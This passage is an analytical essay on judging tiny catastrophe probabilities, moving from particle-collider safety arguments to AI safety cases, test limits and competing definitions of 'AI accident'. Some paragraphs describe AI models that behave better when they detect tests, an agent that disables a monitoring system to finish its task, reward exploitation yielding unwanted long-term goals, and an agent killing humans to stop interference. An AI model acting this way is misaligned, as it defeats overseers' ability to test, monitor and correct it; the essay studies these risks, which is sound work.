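Other evidence relied less on this theory. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei and have been striking the Moon for billions of years. Jaffe and colleagues estimated that about 10²⁸ energetic collisions between iron nuclei had occurred on its surface. RHIC was due to produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions between gold nuclei in ten years. If collisions like these made dangerous strangelets, the Moon should have turned into strange matter long ago.

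But a strangelet might be more likely to survive if it formed at RHIC than if a cosmic ray produced it on the Moon. Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, noted that a cosmic ray hits a stationary target on the Moon, so any strangelet that formed would probably fly off at close to the speed of light and break apart against other nuclei. At RHIC two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge almost at rest.

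Dar and colleagues therefore turned to natural head-on collisions, which occur between cosmic rays in space. Such collisions are rare, but they have been happening for about ten billion years. A slow strangelet produced this way would drift with the surrounding gas until the gas formed a star. It would then consume the star, causing something like a supernova. Astronomers see fewer than about five supernovae per thousand years in a typical galaxy. Using this rate, Dar and colleagues calculated that the chance of RHIC making a dangerous strangelet was below about 2 in a billion per year. They concluded that the collider could run safely for 500 million years.

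This argument also has a gap, because a strangelet that decayed after slightly more than a ten-millionth of a second would vanish long before it reached a star but might last long enough at RHIC to reach the surrounding material. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, discussed possible flaws of this sort. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged in a revised version of their report that the limits drawn from cosmic rays could all fail under unfavorable assumptions.

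They replied that such assumptions did not make a disaster any more likely, and that their case rested on theory anyway. This is fair, but it weakens the claim that the experiment has already happened in nature, because theory is needed to show that the natural version resembles the artificial one in every respect that matters. If the theory is badly wrong, the evidence from the Moon and the stars may be unreliable too.

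### How small a probability is small enough?

Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, separately argued in his 2003 paper that even if the limits were correct, they were not low enough to be reassuring.

Over the ten years that RHIC was due to run, the limit calculated by Dar and colleagues comes to 2 in 100 million. Most people accept risks of that size without a thought. But if everyone on Earth would die, the expected number of deaths is the probability multiplied by the world's population, then about 6 billion:

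0.00000002 × 6,000,000,000 = 120.

Kent thought that clearly no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill exactly 120 people. The most cautious limit on the risk in the revised report by Jaffe and colleagues was about 1 in 100,000, which allows up to 60,000 expected deaths. An earlier version had described a limit of roughly 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". The team withdrew the phrase after Kent criticised it, but he believed the American government had approved the experiment partly on the basis of the original version.

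He also corrected the claim about 500 million years. A risk of up to 2 in a billion per year could add up to a high probability of destroying the Earth over 500 million years.

To find a better standard, Kent turned to British rules for nuclear waste. These required planners to keep reducing the risk until it was below one in a million per year, for accidents that might typically kill about five people. Scaling this up to the whole population gives a maximum acceptable risk of around 10⁻¹⁵ per year, or one in a million billion. Counting future people lowers it further. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years at about its present size, its destruction would mean the loss of roughly 10¹⁷ lives, ten million times the number alive today, and the maximum falls to 10⁻²².

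These are upper limits on acceptable risk. Kent did not claim that the actual risk from RHIC was anywhere near them, and noted that it is exactly zero if current theory is right. He accepted that an experiment's benefits might justify a somewhat larger risk, but said its defenders should then argue that the risk is worth taking, not that it is negligible. Others proposed comparing the collider's risk with that of asteroids, which might cause human extinction with a probability of about one in a billion per year. Kent objected that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Álvaro de Rújula, a co-author of the supernova argument, thought it "absurd" to multiply such a probability by the world's population.

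De Rújula's objection would be stronger if 2 in 100 million were an estimate of the risk, but it was the lowest upper limit the evidence supported, and nobody believed it was an estimate. People had used that limit alone to reassure the public, however, and it is reasonable to judge that reassurance by asking how bad things would be if the risk were that high.

### Why Earth's survival proves little

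Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, found a different problem, which is that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Even if cosmic accidents destroyed most inhabited planets, people on the remaining few would still look back on billions of years without a disaster. The Earth's long history is therefore much weaker evidence of how often such disasters happen than it seems.

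The problem is worst for vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which would spread at the speed of light. Piet Hut and Martin Rees calculated in 1983 that about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's had occurred in the part of the universe that could have affected us. Jaffe and colleagues used this to put the chance that RHIC would trigger vacuum decay below 2 × 10⁻³⁶. But this estimate relies on our having survived those collisions, and nobody would be alive to record it if we hadn't.

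Tegmark and Bostrom looked for evidence without this bias. For strangelets and black holes, they used objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as the other planets in the solar system and stars more than ten billion years old. For vacuum decay, they used the date the Earth formed, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were common, most observers should live on planets that formed much earlier, before their region of space was destroyed. They concluded with 99.9 per cent confidence that natural catastrophes of these kinds sterilise a habitable planet less often than about once in a billion years. Since Jaffe and colleagues had suggested that such events would be at least a thousand times more frequent in nature than in accelerators, this put the risk from accelerators below 10⁻¹² per year.

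Kent disputed this too, objecting in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the Earth's formation date is informative only if a catastrophe could also have prevented the planet from forming. A strangelet that passed through before the solar system formed would probably have been gone by the time it did. In their revised paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thanked Kent for help in spotting loopholes and relied on the formation date only for scenarios such as vacuum decay. Kent also thought that on cautious assumptions the factor of a thousand should be only ten, and that 10⁻¹² was in any case far above what established safety policy would allow.

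### The chance that the argument is wrong

When Tegmark and Bostrom published, RHIC had been relying for five years on a safety report that overlooked this bias. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg took that oversight as a reason to ask, in *Probing the Improbable* (2008), how much to trust a very small probability in a safety report.

They began by distinguishing two probabilities. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. A report can give only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is correct. The public needs to know P(*X*), which is

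P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) P(not *A*).

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is seriously flawed, and a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster if it is. The first half of the formula gives almost exactly 1 in a billion, and the second half gives 1/1,000 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 10 million. The total is about a hundred times the reported risk, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. Ord and colleagues assumed a higher chance of disaster if the argument is flawed, 1 in 1,000, and arrived at a total risk of about 1 in a million.

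A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all of them received the scrutiny given to papers in leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The supernova argument needs about 30 steps. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, far larger than the risk it was meant to measure. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) records that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of collider risks below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be sure enough of a calculation to put the risk that low, even if the calculation gives that figure.

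A mistake can be in the theory, the model that applies it to a particular case, or the arithmetic. Lord Kelvin's theory failed when he estimated the age of the Earth from its heat, because nobody yet knew about radioactivity. Ord and colleagues give Castle Bravo as an example of a failed model, though they rely on the lithium-7 explanation that Bates and Chadwick later disputed.

One objection is that the formula would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues answer that a pencil has no plausible way of doing so, which makes *not* dropping it seem just as likely to be fatal, and the two possibilities cancel out. The chance of disaster if a real safety argument failed is harder to estimate, and they admit that few people have much idea what number to use. For the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), RHIC's more powerful successor at CERN,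 they suppose that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. For the risk to be acceptable, the chance of disaster given a flaw would still have to be below 0.15 per cent, and they think nobody should assume that without a good argument.

They recommended using several independent arguments, and praised a 2008 analysis of black holes at the LHC that Mangano wrote with Steven Giddings. Mangano and Giddings first argue that any such black hole would evaporate. If it did not, it should keep its electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have exposed the danger. If that is wrong too, a black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see. Any of these arguments might fail, but a disaster would require all of them to fail.

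### What could replace cosmic rays for AI?

AI has no equivalent of the old stars that physicists can use as evidence. Tegmark and Bostrom state that their limits do not generally apply to disasters that become possible only through new technology. The limits do cover robots built by other civilizations, though not our own, because their list of natural catastrophes includes annihilation by "a hostile space-colonizing robot race".

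The closest substitute is the record of earlier AI systems, which many people have used without a catastrophe. This is some evidence about new systems that closely resemble the old ones. Jaffe and colleagues knew which quantities mattered, such as how tightly a collision concentrates its energy, so they could argue that RHIC differed only slightly from earlier machines. Nobody knows the comparable quantities for AI, and developers build new systems to do things the old ones couldn't.

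Developers and governments therefore rely on tests before release. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on research on more than 30 advanced systems, in areas including cyber attacks, chemistry and biology. These tests are most useful when a system fails them, because if skilled testers try hard to get a model to help with a biological weapon and it can't, they have good evidence that it lacks the ability. This is the nearest thing in AI to the energy budget in LA-602, since it shows that something the disaster needs is missing. But the test results go out of date as AI models improve, whereas air doesn't become more flammable. Anthropic's models already pass most of the quick biological tests that the company once relied on.

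When a system is able to do harm, testers have to ask whether it would, and clean tests give only limited reassurance. If a system behaves well in *n* independent tests, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95 per cent confidence. (This follows from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.) A million clean tests would therefore leave room for 3,000 failures per billion uses. Lowering that limit to 1 in a billion would take 3 billion clean tests, whereas the physics argument could draw on 10²⁸ cosmic-ray collisions with the Moon.

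The calculation also assumes that a system behaves the same in tests as elsewhere. A model that can detect tests might behave better in them than in real use. If it registered a possible test almost every time, testers would have very few examples of its behavior when it did not. Physicists never had this problem, because nitrogen nuclei fuse at the same rate whether or not anyone is measuring them.

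The AI Security Institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* treats audits before release as one part of oversight, along with monitoring during use and investigation after incidents. Monitoring and investigation can catch a problem that the audit missed, but only if the first serious failure is small enough to survive. Most past technologies met that condition, but a Type-0 technology would not.

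### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The RHIC report was effectively a safety case, though it wasn't called one. An AI developer might argue that its system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try.

A written safety case has an advantage over a list of test results because critics can see which assumptions to challenge. Kent could show that the claim of "a comfortable margin of error" was wrong because Jaffe and colleagues had published their numbers. A good safety case can rule out the dangers it describes if its assumptions hold, but not dangers its writers never thought of. The assumptions are also much less certain in AI than in particle physics. To show that a model would not try to cause harm, a developer would need a reliable account of how training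 produces behaviour, and no such account has nearly as much experimental support as the theory of quarks.

The flawed-argument formula also gives a higher risk for AI than for colliders. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer estimates the risk of catastrophe at 1 in 10,000 in its safety case, that the safety case has a 10 per cent chance of being seriously flawed, and that a serious flaw would mean a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe. The total risk is then about 1 per cent, a hundred times the developer's estimate. In the collider example the risk also rose a hundredfold, but only from 1 in a billion to 1 in 10 million. A better safety case for AI would make flaws less likely, and independent safeguards would make a flaw less likely to end in catastrophe.

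AI developers could adopt some of the proposals made for physics experiments that don't depend on cosmic rays. Ord and colleagues suggest that one team try to estimate the risk objectively while another plays devil's advocate, with each criticising the other in turn. Kent wanted experts with no stake in an experiment to join the debate, and thought that a cautious programme of smaller experiments could have tested the physics before RHIC ran in full.

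### The Compton constant

In 2025 Tegmark, who had become a prominent campaigner on AI safety, proposed that before releasing extremely powerful systems, AI companies should calculate the probability that humans will lose control of superintelligence. He called this probability the Compton constant, after Arthur Compton. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that he had calculated a 90 per cent probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat. PC Gamer quoted him as saying, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hoped that if several companies agreed on a method and calculated the constant, the results would create political pressure for safety measures.

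The name is awkward because Compton's figure may never have been calculated. In an interview published in 1959, the novelist Pearl Buck reported Compton as saying that he would have called off the bomb if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could find no such calculation, and LA-602 contains no probability. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who replied through a colleague that Compton had made the number up "off the top of his head" and that it was "far, far too large".

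A Compton constant for AI could also make a guess look like a measurement. The word "constant" is misleading too, since the probability would depend on the system and the precautions around it. The number would only summarise the tests and arguments behind it, so it could not exclude any danger by itself, and several companies that used the same method might agree because they had all made the same mistake.

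There is still a case for asking companies to publish an estimate, which would at least give critics something to check. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, whose engineers warned against the launch in 1986 without large statistical trials to draw on. It argues that because doing nothing is also a choice, risk managers often have to work with imprecise and disputed probabilities based on expert judgement.

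It would also force companies to say what level of risk they consider acceptable, which Kent wanted physicists to settle before they ran their experiments. Kent's limit for a collider was 10⁻¹⁵ per year, while the planner in Bostrom's 2026 model would launch superintelligence at a one-off risk of 19 per cent, more than a hundred trillion times higher. Better testing would not help companies choose between these limits.

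## Does lack of intent mark out AI accidents?

If the planner in Bostrom's 2026 model launched superintelligence at a 19 per cent risk and everyone died, the deaths would count as an accident by the intent criterion, because the planner did not want them. Many people would find that a strange use of the word. Lack of intent separates AI accidents from deliberate attacks, but it also groups very different kinds of conduct together. Writers on AI also disagree about whose intent matters and whether it has to cover the system's behaviour or only the harm.

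### Unintended behaviour and unintended harm

Zwetsloot and Dafoe call something an accident only if the *system* behaves in a way that nobody intended. Other writers require only that nobody intended the *harm*. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, counts a harm as unintentional if a system built without harmful intent has bad results that nobody wanted. This includes cases where users misuse the system without realising.

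A self-driving car that misreads a junction and hits a wall meets both definitions. But a navigation app might correctly send thousands of drivers down the quickest road, leaving an ambulance stuck behind them. Nobody intended that harm, but the app did what its makers wanted.

A Type-0 catastrophe is always unintended, because Bostrom's "inadvertent" excludes both deliberate harm and harm from a failure to coordinate. If an AI accident is any unintended harm from an AI system, then every Type-0 event that an AI system causes is an AI accident. But not every AI accident is Type-0. A broken vase, for example, is far too small. Even an unintended catastrophe that is large enough may not be Type-0. Bostrom classifies the version of Castle Bravissimo in which the physicists are racing Germany as Type-2a.

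If an accident requires the system to misbehave, accidents and Type-0 catastrophes only partly overlap. If well-coordinated developers relied on a mistaken safety case when they launched an AI system, and it then escaped their control, the resulting catastrophe would be both. If the system did what its designers wanted but had a ruinous side effect they had not noticed, the catastrophe would be Type-0 but not an accident.

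Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) had a side effect of this kind on a smaller scale. Manufacturers began using them in refrigerators around 1930 because they were neither toxic nor flammable, and later put them in spray cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine destroys ozone, which shields the Earth's surface from ultraviolet light. The harm was unintended, but no refrigerator had malfunctioned, so it was not an accident in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense.

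The ozone damage from CFCs was not a Type-0 event either. Governments agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut back CFCs and later phased them out, and the damage never came near Bostrom's threshold. Bostrom mentions in a note that CFCs are also potent greenhouse gases, and he imagines a world where industry needed far more of them and their effect on the climate was dramatic but delayed. He calls this a variant of Type-2b ("worse global warming"), which fits if manufacturers know about the damage and carry on. But if the delay had hidden the damage until it was too late to act, even a well-coordinated world would have kept making CFCs, and the case would be much closer to Type-0.

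It is harder to say when an AI system is working as designed. The cleaning robot that knocks over a vase does what its designer specified but not what the designer had in mind, and Amodei and colleagues count this as an accident. One could similarly argue that refrigerator makers wanted a product that cooled food without damaging the ozone layer. CFCs would then have failed too, and every unintended harm would involve unintended behaviour.

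People don't call ozone damage a failure of the refrigerator, because they don't expect a refrigerator to consider its effects on the atmosphere. But they give AI agents open-ended tasks and expect them to use some judgement. If an agent designed a new refrigerant and overlooked an effect on the ozone layer, its operators could reasonably call that a failure of the agent. As AI systems become more general, fewer of their harmful side effects will count as the system working as designed, so the choice between the two definitions will matter less.

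Lack of intent will still matter for harms that no single system causes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe give the example of Europe's railways before the First World War. Because the timetables interlocked, states had to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all. By one prominent account, this helped start the war and widen it. Historians still argue about how much the railways contributed, but the trains were running as intended. AI could have a similar effect if it helped states find each other's missiles and submarines, since a state that feared losing its nuclear forces might strike first in a crisis.

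### Does the word "accident" hide negligence?

In *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, the machine learning researcher Krueger (2023) objected to the word "accident". ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad.) He expected "irresponsible, reckless, negligent deployment" of AI systems unless regulation prevented it. If that led to catastrophe, he argued, calling it an accident would absolve the people who built and released the technology, because the word suggests that nobody could have predicted the result. He wrote that they should have known better, and that some of them "almost certainly did".

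He did not want to call it misuse either, because that word suggests someone set out to do harm, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world. He thought most people are merely "somewhat selfish" and will accept some risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves. He thought most existential risk from AI was structural in this sense, like climate change.

Several people who work on AI safety replied that calling something an accident does not excuse anyone. John Wentworth said he associated the word with industrial accidents, where there is often a "painfully obvious risk that was not actually mitigated". Rohin Shah pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. Steven Byrnes mentioned the official commission on the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, an American nuclear plant. The commission had "accident" in its name and assigned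 plenty of blame.

Shah added that "structural" might excuse people more easily, since it suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. Krueger called this a good point, but he worried that if people thought of AI catastrophes as accidents, they would conclude that developers just needed to be more careful and would overlook their incentives to be less careful.

Byrnes also argued that people need some word to distinguish a scenario in which an AI kills everyone and the people who switched it on did not want that from one in which they did. He found that newcomers tend to assume he means the deliberate version, however often he tells them otherwise. Rob Bensinger agreed that whether the developers intended the bad outcome was a very natural place to draw a line. Krueger, who had told Byrnes that "a known side-effect is not an accident", asked Bensinger whether "intended"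 meant that the developers had sought the outcome, or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did.

Another commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger thought this would backfire because researchers who did not feel reckless at work would conclude the warning was not about them, and that it would shift attention from the AI's properties to its developers' psychology. He thought the real problem with "accident" was that it sounds minor, since people use the same word for breaking a plate.

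Much of this is a disagreement about English usage, and the participants relied mainly on everyday examples. Later definitions by other writers support both sides. The one in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* does not require anybody to have been careful, which fits Byrnes's view. But *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) defines accidents as failures that occur even though developers have good intentions and are "following reasonable safety practices", which is the meaning Krueger objected to.

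*The AI Risk Spectrum* criticises a "move fast and break things" culture in AI development for conflicting with the methodical testing that prevents accidents. But a developer who skipped that testing would not have followed reasonable safety practices, so any resulting harm would fall outside the definition of an accident. Krueger was right that readers often cannot tell whether a writer who mentions "AI accidents" thinks anybody was at fault. Byrnes accepted that some people hear the word as Krueger does, and said he would try to add a few words of clarification.

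Krueger and Byrnes agreed on more than the title of Krueger's post suggests. Krueger objected mainly to treating accident and misuse as the only two options, and thought the distinction had probably been a useful simplification in the 2016 paper on cleaning robots. Byrnes agreed that the distinction was a poor way to divide existential risk from advanced AI. He imagined two countries at war, each using AI to help it win, and the fighting between the two systems kills everyone. Each AI did what its generals wanted, so he would not call this an accident, but he would not necessarily call it misuse either.

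Misuse is not always deliberate, which is another reason to doubt the dichotomy. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025) applies the word both to attackers who trick a model into writing malicious code and to users who rely in good faith on a chatbot's incorrect medical advice. If "misuse" can include an honest mistake, calling a harm misuse does not establish whether anyone intended it.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

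Krueger illustrated his post with a slide about culpability in law, which has more than two levels. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes that the American Law Institute published in 1962, distinguishes four culpable states of mind. The table applies them to an AI developer whose system causes a catastrophe, with a fifth row for a developer who is not at fault. It also shows where Byrnes and Krueger would probably use the word "accident".

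| State of mind | The developer | Accident for Byrnes? | Accident for Krueger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | wanted the catastrophe | No | No |
| Knowledge | wanted something else but was practically certain that the catastrophe would follow | Yes | No |
| Recklessness | knew of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and took it anyway | Yes | No |
| Negligence | did not notice such a risk but should have | Yes | No |
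| No fault | took reasonable care and could not have foreseen the catastrophe | Yes | Yes |

Byrnes wanted to use "accident" whenever an AI does something its designers never wanted, "regardless of how grossly negligent and reckless people were". He therefore counts everything below purpose as an accident, while Krueger counts only what falls below negligence. They disagree only about the three middle rows, where Krueger expects an AI catastrophe to fall. Seb Farquhar, a commenter, similarly suggested that harms which are negligent but not intended sit between accident and misuse.

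The planner who launches at a 19 per cent risk is hard to classify. The planner knows that the risk is substantial, but recklessness also requires the risk to be *unjustifiable*, and on Bostrom's assumptions the launch is the best choice for people now alive. A surgeon may likewise foresee that an operation could kill a patient who would probably die without it. If the patient dies during the operation, the surgeon is not at fault. Nobody can therefore use the legal categories to judge whether the planner did wrong without first deciding how much risk the benefits of AI would justify.

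A Type-0 event would normally belong in the bottom row. It could also involve negligence, because ordinary scrutiny may be less than is reasonable when the whole planet is at stake. If Kent was right that physicists should have met a far stricter standard before running their collider, a disaster there could have been both Type-0 and negligent. Recklessness is much harder to combine with Type-0, because people who knowingly take a substantial risk cannot easily say that the risk was hidden.

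Krueger's narrow sense of "accident" is therefore much closer to Type-0 than Byrnes's broad one is. Krueger refused to apply the word to AI because the danger is obvious and developers have strong incentives to take it too lightly. These are also the main reasons to think most AI catastrophes would be Type-2a.

### The brake that Uber's engineers switched off

In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system, which would have made the crash a typical AI accident. But Zwetsloot and Dafoe report that later investigations found the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency braking system to prevent the crash, and that engineers had purposely turned that system off. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt they had to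 impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit because of its poor market prospects.

The engineers intended to disable the brake, but nothing suggests they intended anybody to die. The crash was therefore an accident if an accident is an unintended harm. The case is less clear if an accident requires a system to behave in a way its makers did not intend. Nobody wanted the car to hit a pedestrian, but the engineers had arranged for it not to use the emergency brake. Zwetsloot and Dafoe still call the crash an accident.

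To apply the four legal states of mind, we need to know what the engineers expected to happen. The car carried a human operator who was supposed to take over when necessary. If the engineers realised that the operator might react too late and somebody could die, but took that risk for a smoother ride, they were probably reckless. If they assumed without much thought that the operator would always brake in time, they were more likely negligent. If they had good grounds for relying on the operator, they might not have been at fault at all. Nobody intended the death in any of these accounts, though they differ greatly in how much the engineers were at fault.

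The case also involved several people's intentions. The chief executive wanted progress and may not have known about the brake, while the engineers knew about it but did not control the budget. Zwetsloot and Dafoe use the case to argue that better engineers might have helped, but that the pressure on them also had to change. Someone who asks only whether the harm was intended would probably miss that pressure.

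### How the MIT repository codes intent

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of risks that other people have described in published lists and classifications. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026), in *The AI risk repository*, report that it contains 1,725 risks from 74 such frameworks. These totals match its fourth and latest version, which the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) announced in December of that year. The team records whether a human or an AI causes each risk and whether it arises before or after deployment. It also gives each risk one of three codes for intent:

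- **Intentional:** the harm is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Unintentional:** the harm is an unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal.
- **Other:** the framework does not clearly specify the intention.

The team had enough information to code 1,480 of the risks by intent. It coded 35 per cent as intentional and 35 per cent as unintentional. The remaining risks, about 30 per cent or roughly 440, received neither label.

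Many of the 30 per cent of AI risks coded "Other" could probably be either intentional or unintentional. Coders worked from each framework's wording and tried not to infer intent, and a framework might list "increased inequality" without saying whether anyone wants it. The team also used "Other" for risks that spanned both values. Still, people who write about AI risk often do not make intent clear. The percentages count entries in frameworks, so they do not measure how often each kind of harm happens or how bad it is. Some codes may also be wrong, since a single reviewer coded each risk, and Slattery and colleagues have not formally tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

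The repository's definitions use the word "intentional" but depend on what somebody expected, not what they wanted. By this standard, a company that believed Molina and Rowland's warning and went on selling CFCs would have damaged the ozone layer intentionally, even if its managers regretted it. In terms of the legal categories, the repository draws the line between intended and accidental harm just below knowledge. Byrnes draws it higher and Krueger draws it lower, so two people could agree on every fact about a catastrophe and still disagree about whether it was an accident.

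### Whose intent counts when an AI has goals?

The repository's definitions apply to AI systems that pursue goals as well as to people, so a harm can count as intentional when an AI expected it and no human did. Suppose an AI agent disables a monitoring system because the monitor would interfere with its task. The agent's developers would call this unintended behaviour, but under the repository's definitions it could count as an intentional act by an AI.

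Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) goes further and sorts risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the mental work that people can.) It has four categories:

- **Misuse:** a user instructs the AI to cause harm, against the developer's wishes.
- **Misalignment:** the AI knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend.
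- **Mistakes:** the AI causes harm without realising it.
- **Structural risks:** harm comes from the interaction of several agents, none of which is individually at fault.

Misalignment and mistakes are both accidents if only the developer's intent matters. DeepMind separates them because it treats a misaligned AI as an adversary, which requires different precautions than a system that makes mistakes because the world is complicated. The distinction depends on what the system knows, which is harder to establish than what its developer wanted.

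Writers therefore disagree about whether the catastrophe that worries many of them most would be an accident. Byrnes considers an AI seeking power and killing everyone to be clearly unintended, and so an accident. *The AI Risk Spectrum* excludes this case because it defines accidents as happening when people or AI systems do not realise what the consequences will be, and it treats misalignment separately. A 2025 framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI, which the MIT AI Risk Repository added in its December update, also lists loss of control and accidents as separate types of risk. Adding up "accident risk" across these sources would therefore combine different kinds of risk.

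Other classifications use the intent of the company that supplies the system. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, classifies an incident as misuse if somebody used a system outside its provider's intended purpose, even if the system worked as designed. Under its coding rules, coders should not copy the "purpose" field from existing incident databases, because in misuse cases that field often records what the misuser was trying to do. Relying on the provider's stated purpose is sensible for comparing incidents with what companies disclose, but a provider could describe that purpose narrowly enough to make many foreseeable harms look like somebody else's misuse.

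Bensinger considered a person who wants to become a dictator, builds an AI to help, and fails to make it obey. He would call the resulting catastrophe an accident, because what people wanted from an AI makes no difference if they cannot control it. This makes sense for anyone studying how AI systems fail. But the would-be dictator intended harm, though not this harm, and is not one of the normally responsible actors in a Type-0 case, so the catastrophe would be an accident but not a Type-0 one.

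An AI with harmful aims of its own raises a similar problem for Bostrom's typology, since a Type-0 event involves no ill-intentioned actors. If the AI counted as an actor, the catastrophe could not be Type-0, however careful and well coordinated the humans were. But Bostrom was writing about individuals and states with a "recognizably human distribution of motives", so it is more natural to treat the AI's aims as part of the technology, much as the tendency to convert ordinary matter is part of a strangelet. A catastrophe caused by well-intentioned developers could then be Type-0, but whether it was would depend on how much they knew about the system's aims when they launched it.

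## Does ignorance of the hazard mark out AI accidents?

When well-meaning developers launch an AI system with dangerous aims, the less they knew about those aims, the more the catastrophe resembles a Type-0 event. The ignorance criterion, which is mainly about what the developers knew, is useful for distinguishing kinds of accident but poor for distinguishing accidents from everything else, because some writers reserve "accident" for harms that people foresaw and others for harms they did not. The classification can also change while the technology stays the same, as the case of mirror bacteria shows.

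### Unseen risks and foreseen accidents

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, sort extinction risks partly by how they begin. Where a small group of people could trigger the disaster, they ask what the group knows and what it wants:

- **Unseen risk:** the group is unaware of the potential harm.
- **Foreseen accident:** the group knows that the harm is possible, and roughly how it would come about, but does not intend it. (Their own term is "accident risk".)
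- **Malicious risk:** the group knows about the harm and intends it.

A risk is "latent" when many people help cause the damage without knowing about it, as builders did with asbestos. "Many" begins somewhere around 100,000 to a million people, so the staff of an AI laboratory count as few.

An unseen risk is the closest category in this scheme to a Type-0 vulnerability, but it is looser. The harm only has to be possible, whereas in a Type-0 case it is the default outcome. A risk can also count as unseen whether or not a race pushed people into going ahead.

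Cotton-Barratt and colleagues use "accident" in nearly the opposite sense to *The AI Risk Spectrum*, where accidents happen because people or AI systems do not realise what the consequences will be. Suppose a developer describes a danger in its own risk report, releases the model anyway, and the predicted harm occurs. This is a typical accident in Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' scheme, but probably not an accident under the other definition.

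Cotton-Barratt and colleagues say unseen risks are most plausible in areas that include advanced AI and high-energy physics. In one of their examples, an AI agent improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills humans to stop them from interfering with its objectives. They class this risk as unseen to the extent that nobody knew of a machine learning algorithm that could behave that way.

An accident is foreseen only if people have some understanding of its dynamics as well as its possibility. The scenario can therefore count as unforeseen even though it comes from a book that Bostrom published in 2014. In 2020, people could describe how the scenario would end but didn't know which algorithm would start it.

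Five years later, Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described in more detail how a similar disaster could happen. The system learns to exploit flaws in how its developers reward it, comes out of training with a long-term goal they did not want, and becomes able to plan towards that goal. The DeepMind team considered the first part very common and the third very likely as models improve. They were least sure of the second, which they rated "very unlikely to plausible", because they had not yet seen training produce long-term goals this way. The scenario had therefore become somewhat less of an unseen risk and more of a foreseen accident, although nobody had built the agent it describes.

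### Four ways of not knowing

In a note, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that foresight comes in degrees. They would still treat a risk much like an unseen one if the people involved had suspicions, or if somebody else knew. That covers several situations which differ in important ways:

- **Nobody has thought of the hazard.** The manufacturers who put CFCs into refrigerators in the 1930s were not weighing the ozone layer against cold milk.
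- **Experts considered the hazard and wrongly dismissed it.** This is what happens in Bostrom's strangelet scenario.
- **People know the kind of hazard but not its particular form.** The planners of Castle Bravo expected fallout, but not on that scale.
- **Somebody knows, but the people who decide do not.**

The first is the hardest to guard against, because a risk assessment can only quantify events that somebody has listed. *The Epistemology of Technological Risk* gives the example of an electrical system, where an engineer can know the probability of failure without having an overview of the fires and other mishaps the system might cause.

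Bostrom's phrase "hidden risk" easily fits the first two situations. Whether it fits the third depends on how specifically one describes the hazard. "Loss of control" is too broad a description, since it covers almost any AI disaster. But if the hazard is the exact chain of events, almost every accident has been unforeseen, including most car crashes.

### Reasonable beliefs that turn out to be false

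In 1988, an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 suffered a massive fuselage failure over Hawaii. Its designers knew that repeated stress weakens aluminium. But they did not know how the metal would behave with a particular arrangement of rivets, certain manufacturing flaws and years of salty Pacific air, because they had never tested that combination. The safety tests for the regulator missed the problem for the same reason.

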